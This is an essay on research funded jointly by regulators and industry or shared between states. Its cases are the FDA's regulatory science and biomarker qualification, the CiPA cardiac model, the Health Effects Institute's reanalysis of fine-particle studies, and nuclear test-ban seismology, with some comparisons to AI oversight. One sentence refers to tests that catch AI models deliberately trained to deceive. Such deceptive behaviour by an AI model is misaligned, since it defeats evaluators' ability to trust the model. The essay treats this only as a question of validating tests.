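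The same year, the administration asked Congress for $25 million for regulatory science at the FDA in fiscal 2011. The FDA's *Advancing Regulatory Science for Public Health* (2010) sets out plans to spend most of this on outside partnerships and studies. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Challenges in Engaging the Public Policy Community* (2011), $15 million of the request was for research related to nanotechnology, which left $10 million for everything else. Gail Cassell, who had led the expert panel, wrote in the preface to *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science*, by Lebovitz, English and Claiborne (2011), that nobody had ever deliberately appropriated funds for this purpose before. That is not quite right, given the $7.5 million for Critical Path in 2008, though that sum was small enough to overlook.

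The university centres began in October 2011 with grants of $1 million each to the University of Maryland and Georgetown University. The FDA chose two universities near Washington so that academics and agency staff could meet in person, according to the University of Maryland (2011). Maryland's researchers were to study topics such as early signs of liver damage and better ways to assess medical devices. They were also to train people and exchange staff with the agency. The FDA later added Johns Hopkins University and a joint centre at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco.

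The training was probably worth as much as the projects. Susan Ellenberg, a former head of biostatistics at one of the FDA's centres, told the 2010 workshop that the agency's statisticians had little time to develop new methods. Academic statisticians had the time, but often did not know what a regulator could accept. A centre where both groups worked together could help with both problems, although $1 million would not pay for many statisticians.

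### The Institute of Medicine's account

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, held the workshop in February 2010. Its *Barriers to Enhanced Regulatory Science* (2011) gives Cassell's summary of the FDA's difficulties. Since 1981, Congress had given the agency 100 extra duties without funding, yet the agency had fewer staff in 2006 than in 1981. It was losing scientists at twice the rate of other federal agencies. Those who remained had so much reviewing to do that they could seldom do research or even attend a professional course.

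Another speaker, Judith Kramer of Duke University, described the Centers for Education and Research on Therapeutics, a network of research centres that studied how to use medicines well. A separate federal agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, funded the network, and a steering committee coordinated its work. In the Institute of Medicine's *Potential Models for Building a Regulatory Science Infrastructure* (2011), Kramer says the network was ultimately underfunded but that the idea behind it led to Sentinel, the FDA's national system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Sentinel searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm, so the FDA no longer has to wait for doctors to report it.

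These are the views of individual speakers, and the Institute did not endorse them as findings. Most of the speakers wanted more money for regulatory science, and drug companies were among the workshop's sponsors. Kramer's example suggests that a funder should not judge such a programme only by what it produces before its grant ends, though it does not show that the FDA needed the earlier centres to build Sentinel.

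### How qualification works

A company can always argue in its own drug application that a new test is good enough. The FDA then judges the test for that one drug, largely in confidence, and the next company has to make the argument again. Qualification avoids this repetition because the FDA evaluates the test separately from any product, publishes its decision, and lets everyone use the test on the same terms. Congress wrote the current procedure into law in 2016.

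A company, university or consortium first sends the FDA a short letter describing the proposed method and the problem it would solve. The agency then decides whether the idea is worth pursuing.

The applicant must also state a context of use, meaning the purpose and limits within which people may rely on the method. For example, "this protein indicates kidney damage" is too vague unless the applicant also specifies which species or patients the test is for, what result counts as a warning, and what decision would follow. The context determines how much evidence the FDA needs. A test that only helps researchers choose patients for a trial needs less evidence than one that replaces proof that a drug helps people, because less is at stake. Woodcock and Woosley say that most uses need far less data than replacing that proof does.

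The applicant then sends the FDA a plan that lists the existing data, the gaps and the studies that would fill them. After the FDA comments, the applicant runs the studies and submits the full results. These must show that the method gives consistent measurements, for example when different laboratories test the same sample. They must also show that the measurement follows the outcome people care about, which even a very precise test may fail to do.

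The FDA then rejects the method or accepts it, perhaps for a narrower use than the applicant wanted. Any company can use an accepted method within the stated context without proving its value again. The FDA still judges each company's results, and it can change or withdraw the qualification if new evidence undermines it.

The kidney markers from C-Path's consortium were an early example, before the 2016 law. The standard blood tests often don't detect kidney damage until it is considerable. The companies pooled studies in which they had given rats drugs that harm the kidneys, along with drugs that do not. They measured certain proteins in the rats' urine and compared the levels with what pathologists saw in the kidneys under a microscope. In 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart accepted seven of these proteins for use in rat studies, alongside the standard blood tests.

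The decision did not cover routine use in people. Researchers can examine a rat's kidneys after an experiment but not a healthy volunteer's, so they had to find other ways to link the markers to kidney damage in humans. The FDA qualified a set of urine markers for early human trials in 2018, ten years later. A test that catches AI models deliberately trained to deceive would similarly need further evidence before a regulator could trust it on ordinary models.

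### The old test for dangerous heart rhythms

The heart case took even longer. At each heartbeat, electrically charged atoms flow into the heart's muscle cells. Potassium then flows out, much of it through a channel called hERG, and resets the cells for the next beat. A drug that blocks hERG delays the reset, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The QT interval is the time from the start of the electrical signal to the end of the reset. Occasionally the delay sets off torsade de pointes, a fast, abnormal rhythm that can kill.

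Around 2000, several drugs left the market for this reason, including the stomach drug cisapride. In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing guidelines, adopted two on this problem. S7B covers laboratory and animal tests, including a test for hERG block. E14 covers QT measurements in people, and normally called for a dedicated trial to rule out an average lengthening of about 10 milliseconds. A typical QT interval is around 400 milliseconds.

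*General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* describes this approach as highly successful at keeping new drugs with a potential torsade risk off the market. But many drugs that block hERG or lengthen the QT interval hardly ever cause torsade. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible drugs are dangerous. A test that flags all 50, along with 30% of the other 950, will raise 335 alarms, of which 285 (85%) will be false.

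Companies often dropped a drug as soon as they found that it blocked hERG, before they had spent much on it. Nobody knows how many useful medicines were lost this way, because the drugs never reached patients. The FDA was also unlikely to hear complaints about these losses, since patients did not know about the drugs.

### The FDA's own trials

The false alarms probably occurred because some drugs block several channels. Verapamil, an old heart and blood pressure medicine, delays the reset by blocking hERG, but also speeds it up by blocking a channel that lets calcium into the cell. The two effects can roughly cancel out. Blocking the late sodium current, a small flow of sodium into the cell, can also offset the delay.

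FDA researchers tested this idea in a trial published in 2014, in which 22 healthy volunteers took four drugs and a placebo on separate occasions. One drug, dofetilide, blocks almost nothing but hERG, while the other three also block calcium or late sodium currents. The researchers split the reset phase on the ECG into an early and a late part. Blocking hERG lengthened both parts, but also blocking the other currents shortened the early part. An ordinary ECG could therefore help show which kind of drug a person had taken.

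In a second trial, published in 2016, the researchers gave volunteers dofetilide together with drugs that block the late sodium current. The added drugs reduced the QT lengthening by about 20 milliseconds, all of it in the early part of the interval. This trial provided better evidence than the first because the researchers produced the protective effect deliberately.

A third trial, published in 2019, had less clear results. It tested three treatments whose effects on different channels should balance, with about ten people taking each. Two kept any lengthening of the early part within the 10-millisecond limit the researchers had set in advance. The third, ranolazine, narrowly exceeded it. With so few people per drug, this could easily be chance, but it was a reason not to rely on the ECG measure alone.

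No company had much reason to pay for these trials, because most of the drugs were old and the findings would help competitors as much as the company that paid.

### A model of the heart cell

In 2013 researchers, companies and regulators met at the FDA's headquarters to plan a replacement for the 2005 approach. Their project, the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), has four parts. Laboratories measure how a drug affects several channels, and a computer model of a human heart cell combines the results. Researchers then look for unexpected effects in heart cells grown from stem cells, and finally in the ECGs of people in early trials.

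FDA staff did much of the modelling. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) describes the main test of the model. A team of heart specialists chose 28 existing drugs and sorted them into high, intermediate and low risk of torsade. The modellers used 12 training drugs to adjust the model and set its cut-offs. They then froze the model and cut-offs and applied them to the other 16, the validation drugs. The project's steering committee had agreed beforehand on how to measure success.

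For each drug, the model takes in the measured effects on four currents and calculates qNet, the net electric charge that flows through certain channels during one heartbeat. It does this at one to four times the highest concentration of the drug that normally circulates freely in a patient's blood. The drug's score is the average:

score = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4

Here q₃, for example, is the value of qNet at three times the normal peak. A lower score means a higher risk. With hand-run laboratory measurements, a drug scoring below 0.0579 microcoulombs per microfarad counted as high risk, one above 0.0689 as low risk, and one in between as intermediate.

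Li and colleagues tested the model on 16 validation drugs, 11 of intermediate or high risk and five of low risk. They ran the test twice, once with hand-run measurements of all four currents and once with automated measurements of three of them. The likelihood ratios they report imply that, with the hand-run measurements, the model flagged ten of the 11 riskier drugs and wrongly flagged one of the five low-risk ones. With the automated measurements, it flagged nine of the 11 and none of the five.

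They also tested how often the model would rank a riskier drug above a low-risk one, given one of each. It did so 89% of the time with the hand-run data and 98% with the automated data. It was worse at sorting drugs into the three categories, with average errors of about 0.20 and 0.26, roughly equivalent to putting one drug in five, or one in four, into a neighbouring category.

With hand-run measurements, the model rated metoprolol, a common heart medicine, as intermediate risk, although the specialists had called it low risk. The hand-run experiments had apparently underestimated how much the drug blocks the late sodium current, so the model did not account for all of its protective effect. With the automated data, the model classified metoprolol correctly but made errors with disopyramide and domperidone. Some of the errors therefore came from the laboratory measurements, and Li and colleagues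 called for standard procedures and quality checks. They also noted that the model may not account for some of what happens in the body, such as the effects of other medicines a patient takes.

### How good was the evidence?

Freezing the model was the best feature of the study, because it stopped the modellers from adjusting their cut-offs to classify the validation drugs correctly. However, the two tests were not fully independent, since they shared the same hERG measurements. The specialists had also based their risk categories partly on opinion, because torsade is too rare for anyone to know how often each drug causes it.

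Sixteen drugs is a small number. If the five low-risk drugs were a random sample, a model that wrongly flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 45%, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs of an AI model. Li and colleagues' ranges, such as 84% to 95% for the first ranking figure, mostly reflect uncertainty in the laboratory measurements and do not account for the chance that a different set of drugs would have been harder.

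Researchers also disagree about whether regulators need such a complicated model. *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* applies a much simpler formula to the same 28 drugs and notes that a few groups have questioned the complex model. Li and colleagues found that simple formulas of this type did worse than their own score. They also tested a measure based only on how long the cell's electrical signal lasts, which is closer to the old QT approach. Its average error on all 28 drugs with hand-run data was about 0.31, compared with 0.16 for their score. The case for looking at several channels therefore seems stronger than the case for any particular way of combining them.

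FDA staff helped to build the model and then reported on how well it worked. A regulator that does research can become attached to its own method in this way. But the agency published the software, outside laboratories made many of the measurements, and the study lists the drugs for which the model was wrong. Other researchers could therefore check the result and propose a simpler method, and some did.

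### What changed in 2022

In February 2022 the ICH adopted new guidance on how to apply S7B and E14. It kept both guidelines, so companies still test for hERG block and look for QT effects in animals and people. The main change was to give the laboratory and animal results more weight. If a company does these tests to a good standard and they show little risk, it can combine the results with ECGs from its ordinary early trials and, in some cases, skip a dedicated QT trial.

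If a drug does block hERG, the company can investigate further with tests on other channels and a computer model. The guidance sets out principles for such a model, including validation on drugs with known risks and an account of the uncertainty in its inputs. It does not require any specific model, including the CiPA model. A low-risk score can support a company's case, but it is not enough by itself to outweigh a clear QT effect in people.

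CiPA began as an attempt to replace a test that rejected too many drugs. Nine years later, regulators had kept the test, improved how laboratories carry it out, and allowed other evidence to help explain a bad result. CiPA's founders had hoped for more, but the outcome is reasonable because the validation covered only 16 drugs and the side effect can kill. A company whose drug blocks several channels now has a recognised way to argue that the drug is safe.

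### Research funding in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's support for outside research grew after the first small grants. NIH RePORTER's *Critical Path to Public Private Partnerships* lists an $18.4 million FDA award to C-Path in fiscal 2022, more than twice what Congress gave the whole Critical Path Initiative in 2008. But the agency's research is spread across its product centres, a toxicology laboratory in Arkansas and grants, so no single budget line shows how much it spends on research. The administration asked for about $6.8 billion for the entire agency in fiscal 2026, slightly less than the year before, and industry user fees were to supply about half.

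In March 2025 the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 full-time posts. The department said the cuts would not affect inspectors or the people who review drugs, devices and food, but it gave no such assurance for scientists who develop and check test methods.

The FDA will need those scientists for its own plans. In April 2025 it announced that it would phase out animal testing requirements for antibody drugs and some other medicines, in favour of computer models and tests on human cells. Someone has to show that each new method predicts harm in people at least as well as the animal test it replaces. Later that year the NIH committed $87 million to a centre that will develop standard organoids, small clusters of human cells that imitate an organ. As in 2010, most of the new money for better tests came from the NIH, while the FDA would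 have to decide whether to trust the results.

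## The Health Effects Institute: research funded jointly by a regulator and an industry

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit organisation in Boston that funds research on how air pollution affects health. Half of its core budget comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets national limits on air pollution, and the other half comes from companies that make vehicles and engines. Neither the EPA nor the companies choose HEI's studies or interpret the results, whereas the NRC shared some experiments with industry but interpreted the results itself.

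### Why both sides paid

In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. The companies and the EPA already disagreed about the science behind emission limits. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022) calls the research they produced "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Greenbaum was HEI's president when he wrote this, so he had an interest in contrasting HEI with earlier research, but his account is plausible. A regulator has reason to doubt a car company's finding that exhaust is harmless, and the company may suspect that the regulator picks studies to justify its rules.

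In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the chief executives of the vehicle companies looked for a better arrangement, and HEI opened in 1980. The companies would have had to pay for testing anyway, and a study was of little use to them if the EPA did not believe it.

### How HEI keeps its sponsors at a distance

The head of the EPA and the industry sponsors must both approve the members of HEI's board, so each side can block the other's allies. No current employee of a sponsor can join the board. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, selects studies by competition and oversees them. The Review Committee, which takes no part in the studies, examines the finished work. This separation is useful because people who chose a study may want it to look like a success.

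Sponsors do influence the topics. HEI writes a research plan every five years after consulting them, along with scientists, environmental groups and others.

Researchers can publish in journals without HEI's approval, but they must also report every analysis they ran to HEI, including those that found no effect. Even if a pollutant is harmless, a researcher who runs 20 tests may well appear to find an effect in one of them by chance. The researcher might mention only that result in a journal article, but HEI's reviewers would see all 20.

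In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012) told Congress that at least two statisticians take part in each review and that HEI has a contractual right to the underlying data. HEI publishes every report, whatever it found, with a commentary by the Review Committee. It takes no position on policy, because its board fears that people would read later results as a defence of that position. HEI does not exclude scientists just because they once took money from industry or the EPA, since Greenbaum thinks that would rule out some of the best experts.

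Congress asked its own auditors to examine the arrangement after a few years. The GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reports that EPA and industry officials considered the work credible and objective. HEI then had 49 projects, costing about $15 million, though it had finished only four. The EPA was getting two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it paid.

### The dispute over fine particles

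HEI's best-known project checked two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. In 1993 Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues published the Six Cities Study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later, Arden Pope and colleagues reported on 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society (ACS) had been following since 1982. In the 50 cities with fine-particle data, death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

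The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists questioned the studies. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the main scientific objections. Critics including Suresh Moolgavkar, of the University of Washington, and the consultant Frederick Lipfert thought the studies might not have fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. If people in dirtier cities also smoked more, smoking could have caused deaths that the studies attributed to pollution. Sverre Vedal, of the University of British Columbia, objected that a few years of pollution measurements gave little information about long-term exposure.

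The critics also wanted the data. Some argued that anything researchers produce with federal money should be public. Others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and that they and their institutions had rights over the data. Nobody could check the calculations without the records, but the records described people's health and how they died. In April 1997 a Harvard dean offered HEI access to the Six Cities data so that it could organise an independent reanalysis, and the ACS later did the same.

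### Choosing the people to check the studies

HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Moolgavkar and Vedal joined the panel, and Lipfert sat on a separate advisory board with people from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA and the American Lung Association. The critics therefore helped decide what to test, which made it harder for them to say later that HEI had avoided the difficult questions.

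Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. After assessing their expertise, the panel looked for three conflicts of interest: research meant to support a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

The parties spent months negotiating access to the data and signed an agreement in March 1998. Krewski's team could use all the original data but had to keep it in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but did not take part in the reanalysis. A separate panel, drawn partly from HEI's Review Committee, reviewed the finished work.

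### What the team found

The team first compared the computer files with random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study. It found that a programming error in the Six Cities Study had cut short the follow-up of some participants, mostly in two of the cleaner cities. In the ACS study, programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women, nearly a tenth of all the deaths that should have been included. Correcting these errors barely changed the results.

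The team had no raw pollution measurements from the ACS study to check, so it built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

It then repeated the original calculations. A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate is 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk |
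|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| ACS | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Each study's results matched its reanalysis more closely than they matched the other study's results. Both studies used a statistical model that multiplies the risk by the same factor for each extra microgram, so the relative risk for 10 micrograms is the reported figure raised to the power of 10 divided by the difference in particle levels. That is 1.28^(10/18.6), or about 1.14, for the Six Cities Study and 1.18^(10/24.5), or about 1.07, for the ACS study. The estimated effect was therefore roughly twice as large in the Six Cities Study. Repeating the calculations could not explain this gap, and the reviewers warned that a study of only six cities has inherent limits.

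The team also tested whether different assumptions would change the results. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status to the analysis made little difference. When the team accounted for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the link between pollution and deaths became much weaker but remained statistically significant. In the ACS study, the link also weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil.

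Another difficulty was that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so a statistical model that treats each city as separate evidence can understate the uncertainty in its results. Correcting for this weakened the link between fine particles and deaths but did not remove it. HEI's reviewers thought the correction might have gone too far, because fine particles spread across whole regions.

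The team concluded that more than one part of the pollution mixture might be causing deaths. The reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind can establish cause and effect.

### What happened to the dispute

The reanalysis answered the suspicion that the original results came from bad data or faulty arithmetic, but it did not settle how much harm fine particles do at each level of pollution. According to *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012), Moolgavkar still objected in 2005 and 2007, but to the statistical models. He questioned, for example, whether risk rises in a straight line with pollution, and noted that the studies had few observations at or below the existing limits.

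HEI later funded research relevant to such questions. DieselNet, a trade news site, describes an extension of the ACS study to 18 years of follow-up. HEI also chose three teams to study low levels of pollution, using data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Greenbaum told a workshop that all three found links between these levels and poor health, according to the National Academies' summary, *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023).

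The political argument has continued despite better evidence. The EPA (2025) said in its budget request for fiscal 2026 that it would continue to review its air-quality standards and "retain or revise" them, while considering "common-sense regulatory approaches".

### Can the sponsors still influence the research?

At the same workshop, Gary Ruskin of the campaign group U.S. Right to Know called a partnership like HEI a "nonstarter" for research on food and chemicals. He said documents from Coca-Cola and other food companies showed a strategy of using partnerships to limit what governments could do. This evidence is about other industries, but it shows why a company might want to join a body like HEI even if it could not alter results, since it could still steer the body away from some questions.

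Greenbaum answered that sponsors help set priorities but have no part in choosing research teams, overseeing their work or reviewing the results. He also pointed out that public money for environmental health research had fallen, so researchers needed a way to use private money without the worst effects of industry influence.

Joint funding could still favour questions that bother neither side. In 1986 the EPA rated at least 44% of HEI's research as highly relevant to current regulatory and policy issues, so up to 56% may have been less relevant. The GAO suggested more open discussion between the EPA and HEI so that they could agree on more relevant projects. That might make the research more useful to the EPA, but it would also give one sponsor more influence over the topics.

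HEI has taken on some controversial questions, and its results have not always suited one side. The low-level pollution studies, which the sponsors had urged, could support tighter limits, but an experiment that exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone found few effects on the heart and blood vessels. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Car companies had helped to pay for HEI's programme but could not stop it from publishing this finding. However, a list of published studies cannot show which questions the sponsors discouraged.

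### Funding and standing in 2025 and 2026

Sponsors renew their funding every five years. Greenbaum presents this as a chance to refocus the research, but it also gives sponsors leverage because they can stop paying. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The current grant is $15 million for September 2025 to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award records. If the companies match the EPA's contribution, HEI has $20 million less for these five years than it had for 2015 to 2020.

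The EPA itself faced a much larger threat when the president proposed halving its 2026 budget, but Congress cut it by only 4%, according to the advocacy group Healthy Schools Network's *EPA’s School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*. The federal record of HEI's grant lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among its goals. This suggests that HEI's public sponsor now has aims other than measuring harm, though it does not give the EPA control over the findings.

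HEI published eight reports from its main air pollution programme in 2025 and expects to fund 20 to 40 studies during the EPA grant. Its annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors, down from 28 in 2000, though mergers may explain part of the fall. HEI also uses joint funding for research on oil and gas production, and its other supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute.

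### Would the model work for AI?

A government and several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) could copy most of HEI's rules. They could split the cost, agree on a board and let separate committees choose and review the studies. Developers already contribute to some alignment research funds, so they might be willing to pay. The circumstances that made HEI work would be harder to reproduce.

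Vehicle companies faced legal limits on emissions whether or not they joined HEI, so they had a reason to want research that the regulator would believe. But most AI safety institutes cannot block a model, so a developer that disliked the research could leave a similar program and keep selling its products.

HEI also had many industry sponsors. If 28 companies share half the budget equally, each pays less than 2% of the total, and HEI can survive if one leaves. If five AI developers shared half the budget of a similar institute, each would pay 10%. A government could promise to cover the loss if one left, or replace voluntary payments with a levy, but either would require more political commitment than the original agreement.

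The biggest difference is that a frontier AI developer controls its models and the records of how it trained them. Scientists can measure city air without a car company's permission, and the disputed health records belonged to a university and a charity that both invited HEI to examine them. Researchers can freely study models that developers have released for download, but their findings may not apply to the most advanced ones. A joint AI institute would therefore need a contract that gives outside researchers access and specifies in advance what they can publish. HEI's 1998 agreement is a reasonable starting point, since it combined full access with secure storage and public results.

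That agreement took 11 months to negotiate, and HEI published the reanalysis more than two years later. The delay was tolerable because the health effects of fine particles had not changed in the meantime. An AI developer might replace its models several times over the same period, so a joint institute would need to arrange access before a dispute began.

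## Research shared between states: test-ban seismology and the Halden reactor

The EPA and the vehicle companies answer to the same courts, but governments that share research usually have no court to turn to if a partner cheats. Still, American and Soviet scientists developed ways to detect each other's nuclear tests, partly by working together. Regulators and companies from about 20 countries jointly ran experiments in Norway's Halden reactor for six decades.

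### The experts in Geneva

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a way to monitor a ban before politicians negotiated one. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev at first called this a delaying tactic but accepted it in May 1958.

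Experts from four communist and four Western countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. Underground tests were the hardest problem because they release little of the radioactive debris that other countries can collect after a test in the open air, and the shaking they cause can be confused with that of the thousands of earthquakes each year. The experts had records of only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They nevertheless agreed that a "workable and effective control system" for a test ban was feasible, and diplomats began negotiating that October.

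The same month, the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded from these records that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data, but sent its experts to a second meeting in November 1959.

The two delegations fitted different formulas to the same five explosions. With M for the seismic magnitude, Y for the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, the formulas were:

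American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap greatly affected the monitoring problem. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

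Part of the gap came from the choice of data. The Soviet scientists wanted to exclude two Californian stations that had given low readings, along with all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, whose readings they considered unreliable. Excluding these stations raised the average magnitude for one 22-kiloton test from 4.8 to 5.1. The delegations also argued about the American seismograph, and about a theory that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The Americans thought a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets replied that it would have almost no effect, or might even strengthen the signal.

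Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation was divided over a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe supported a ban but defended the cavity theory, which made one harder to achieve. Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement. With so few explosions to study, experts could sincerely reach the answer their government preferred.

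In 1963 the two countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical problems of monitoring a complete ban had all become apparent by then.

### Vela Uniform

The US government responded to the shortage of data with Vela Uniform, a research programme run by the Defense Department's research agency. Barth reports that the department increased government funding for seismology more than 30-fold in the early 1960s.

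Some of the money paid for experiments that could settle the Geneva arguments. In 1964 researchers exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb in a Mississippi salt dome, and two years later they exploded a much smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. This was far less than the American theory had allowed for, but enough to show that the Soviet scientists had been wrong to dismiss the effect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, gives the same figure for low-frequency waves. It estimates that a cavity weakens high-frequency waves by a factor of only about seven to ten, so it is harder to hide a test from instruments that record those frequencies.

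Vela Uniform also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which placed identical instruments at about 120 stations in some 60 countries during the 1960s. Scientists could therefore compare readings from different stations without first arguing about the equipment. Local universities and observatories ran the stations, and anyone could order copies of the records. The records also helped geologists show how the Earth's tectonic plates move.

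The United States paid to supply the instruments and gave the results away. Much of the benefit went to other countries, but the United States badly needed to know about Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had no stations in the network, but instruments elsewhere detected its explosions. In 1985, for example, detectors in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away.

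### How large were the Soviet tests?

In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for another 16 years, but both governments said they were respecting the limit. The United States therefore had to estimate the size of each Soviet test from its seismic waves, using a relation of this form:

mb = a + b log Y

Here mb is the magnitude calculated from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. Researchers worked out both constants from explosions of known yield, mainly at the American test site in Nevada.

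The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of these waves. Beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is old, cold and solid and lets more of the energy through. The same bomb therefore produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, so *a* was larger there. Many seismologists put the difference at about 0.35.

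Suppose the Soviet Union explodes a bomb of yield Y. The recorded magnitude is

mb = a + 0.35 + b log Y

where a is the Nevada value. An analyst who ignores the difference in the rock looks for the yield Y′ that would give this magnitude in Nevada:

mb = a + b log Y′

Setting the two expressions equal gives log Y′ − log Y = 0.35/b, so the analyst overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/b). With b = 0.75, this is 10^0.467, or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of about 440 kilotons.

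In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) say that studies had demonstrated the difference by the early 1970s but that the US government did not accept it until 1977. The government then chose a correction of only 0.2, although they say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. If the true difference was 0.35, the remaining error of 0.15 would still make a 150-kiloton test look like one of nearly 240 kilotons. Evernden had done some of the early research himself, so he was partly defending his own work.

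The Reagan administration told Congress in 1987 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some conservatives thought any correction was an excuse for Soviet cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid a confrontation, since it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear legal. With b at 0.75, a correction of 0.2 reduces 300 kilotons to about 160, which helps explain why critics found it convenient. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk also became much stronger about two years after the limit took effect.

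The correction did not depend on Soviet honesty, however. Explosions also produce waves that travel along the Earth's surface, and these largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet tests, uncorrected waves through the interior gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. Separate evidence, from the time waves took to reach different stations, suggested a difference of about 0.45.

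These methods indicated that large violations were unlikely but could not rule out small ones. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, who used a correction of 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests. The results differ partly because the two groups used different formulas to convert magnitudes to yields.

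The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When researchers applied the same method to American tests, roughly the same number appeared to exceed it. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries sometimes tested close to the limit. The office concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the treaty.

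Combining several measurements reduces random error. At the Nevada site, combining three types of seismic wave reduced the uncertainty in the estimated yield from a factor of 1.45 to a factor of 1.33, where the true yield would fall within the stated factor of the estimate 95% of the time. But combining measurements does not remove an error that pushes them all in the same direction. An alignment test checked only on one company's models could have a similar error when used on another company's.

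### The joint experiment of 1988

To measure the difference directly, American scientists needed to know the true yield of an explosion at the Soviet site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, began this work by agreeing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismographs near Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size.

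The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method does not depend on the rock hundreds of kilometres away, but it requires foreign technicians to work near the bomb.

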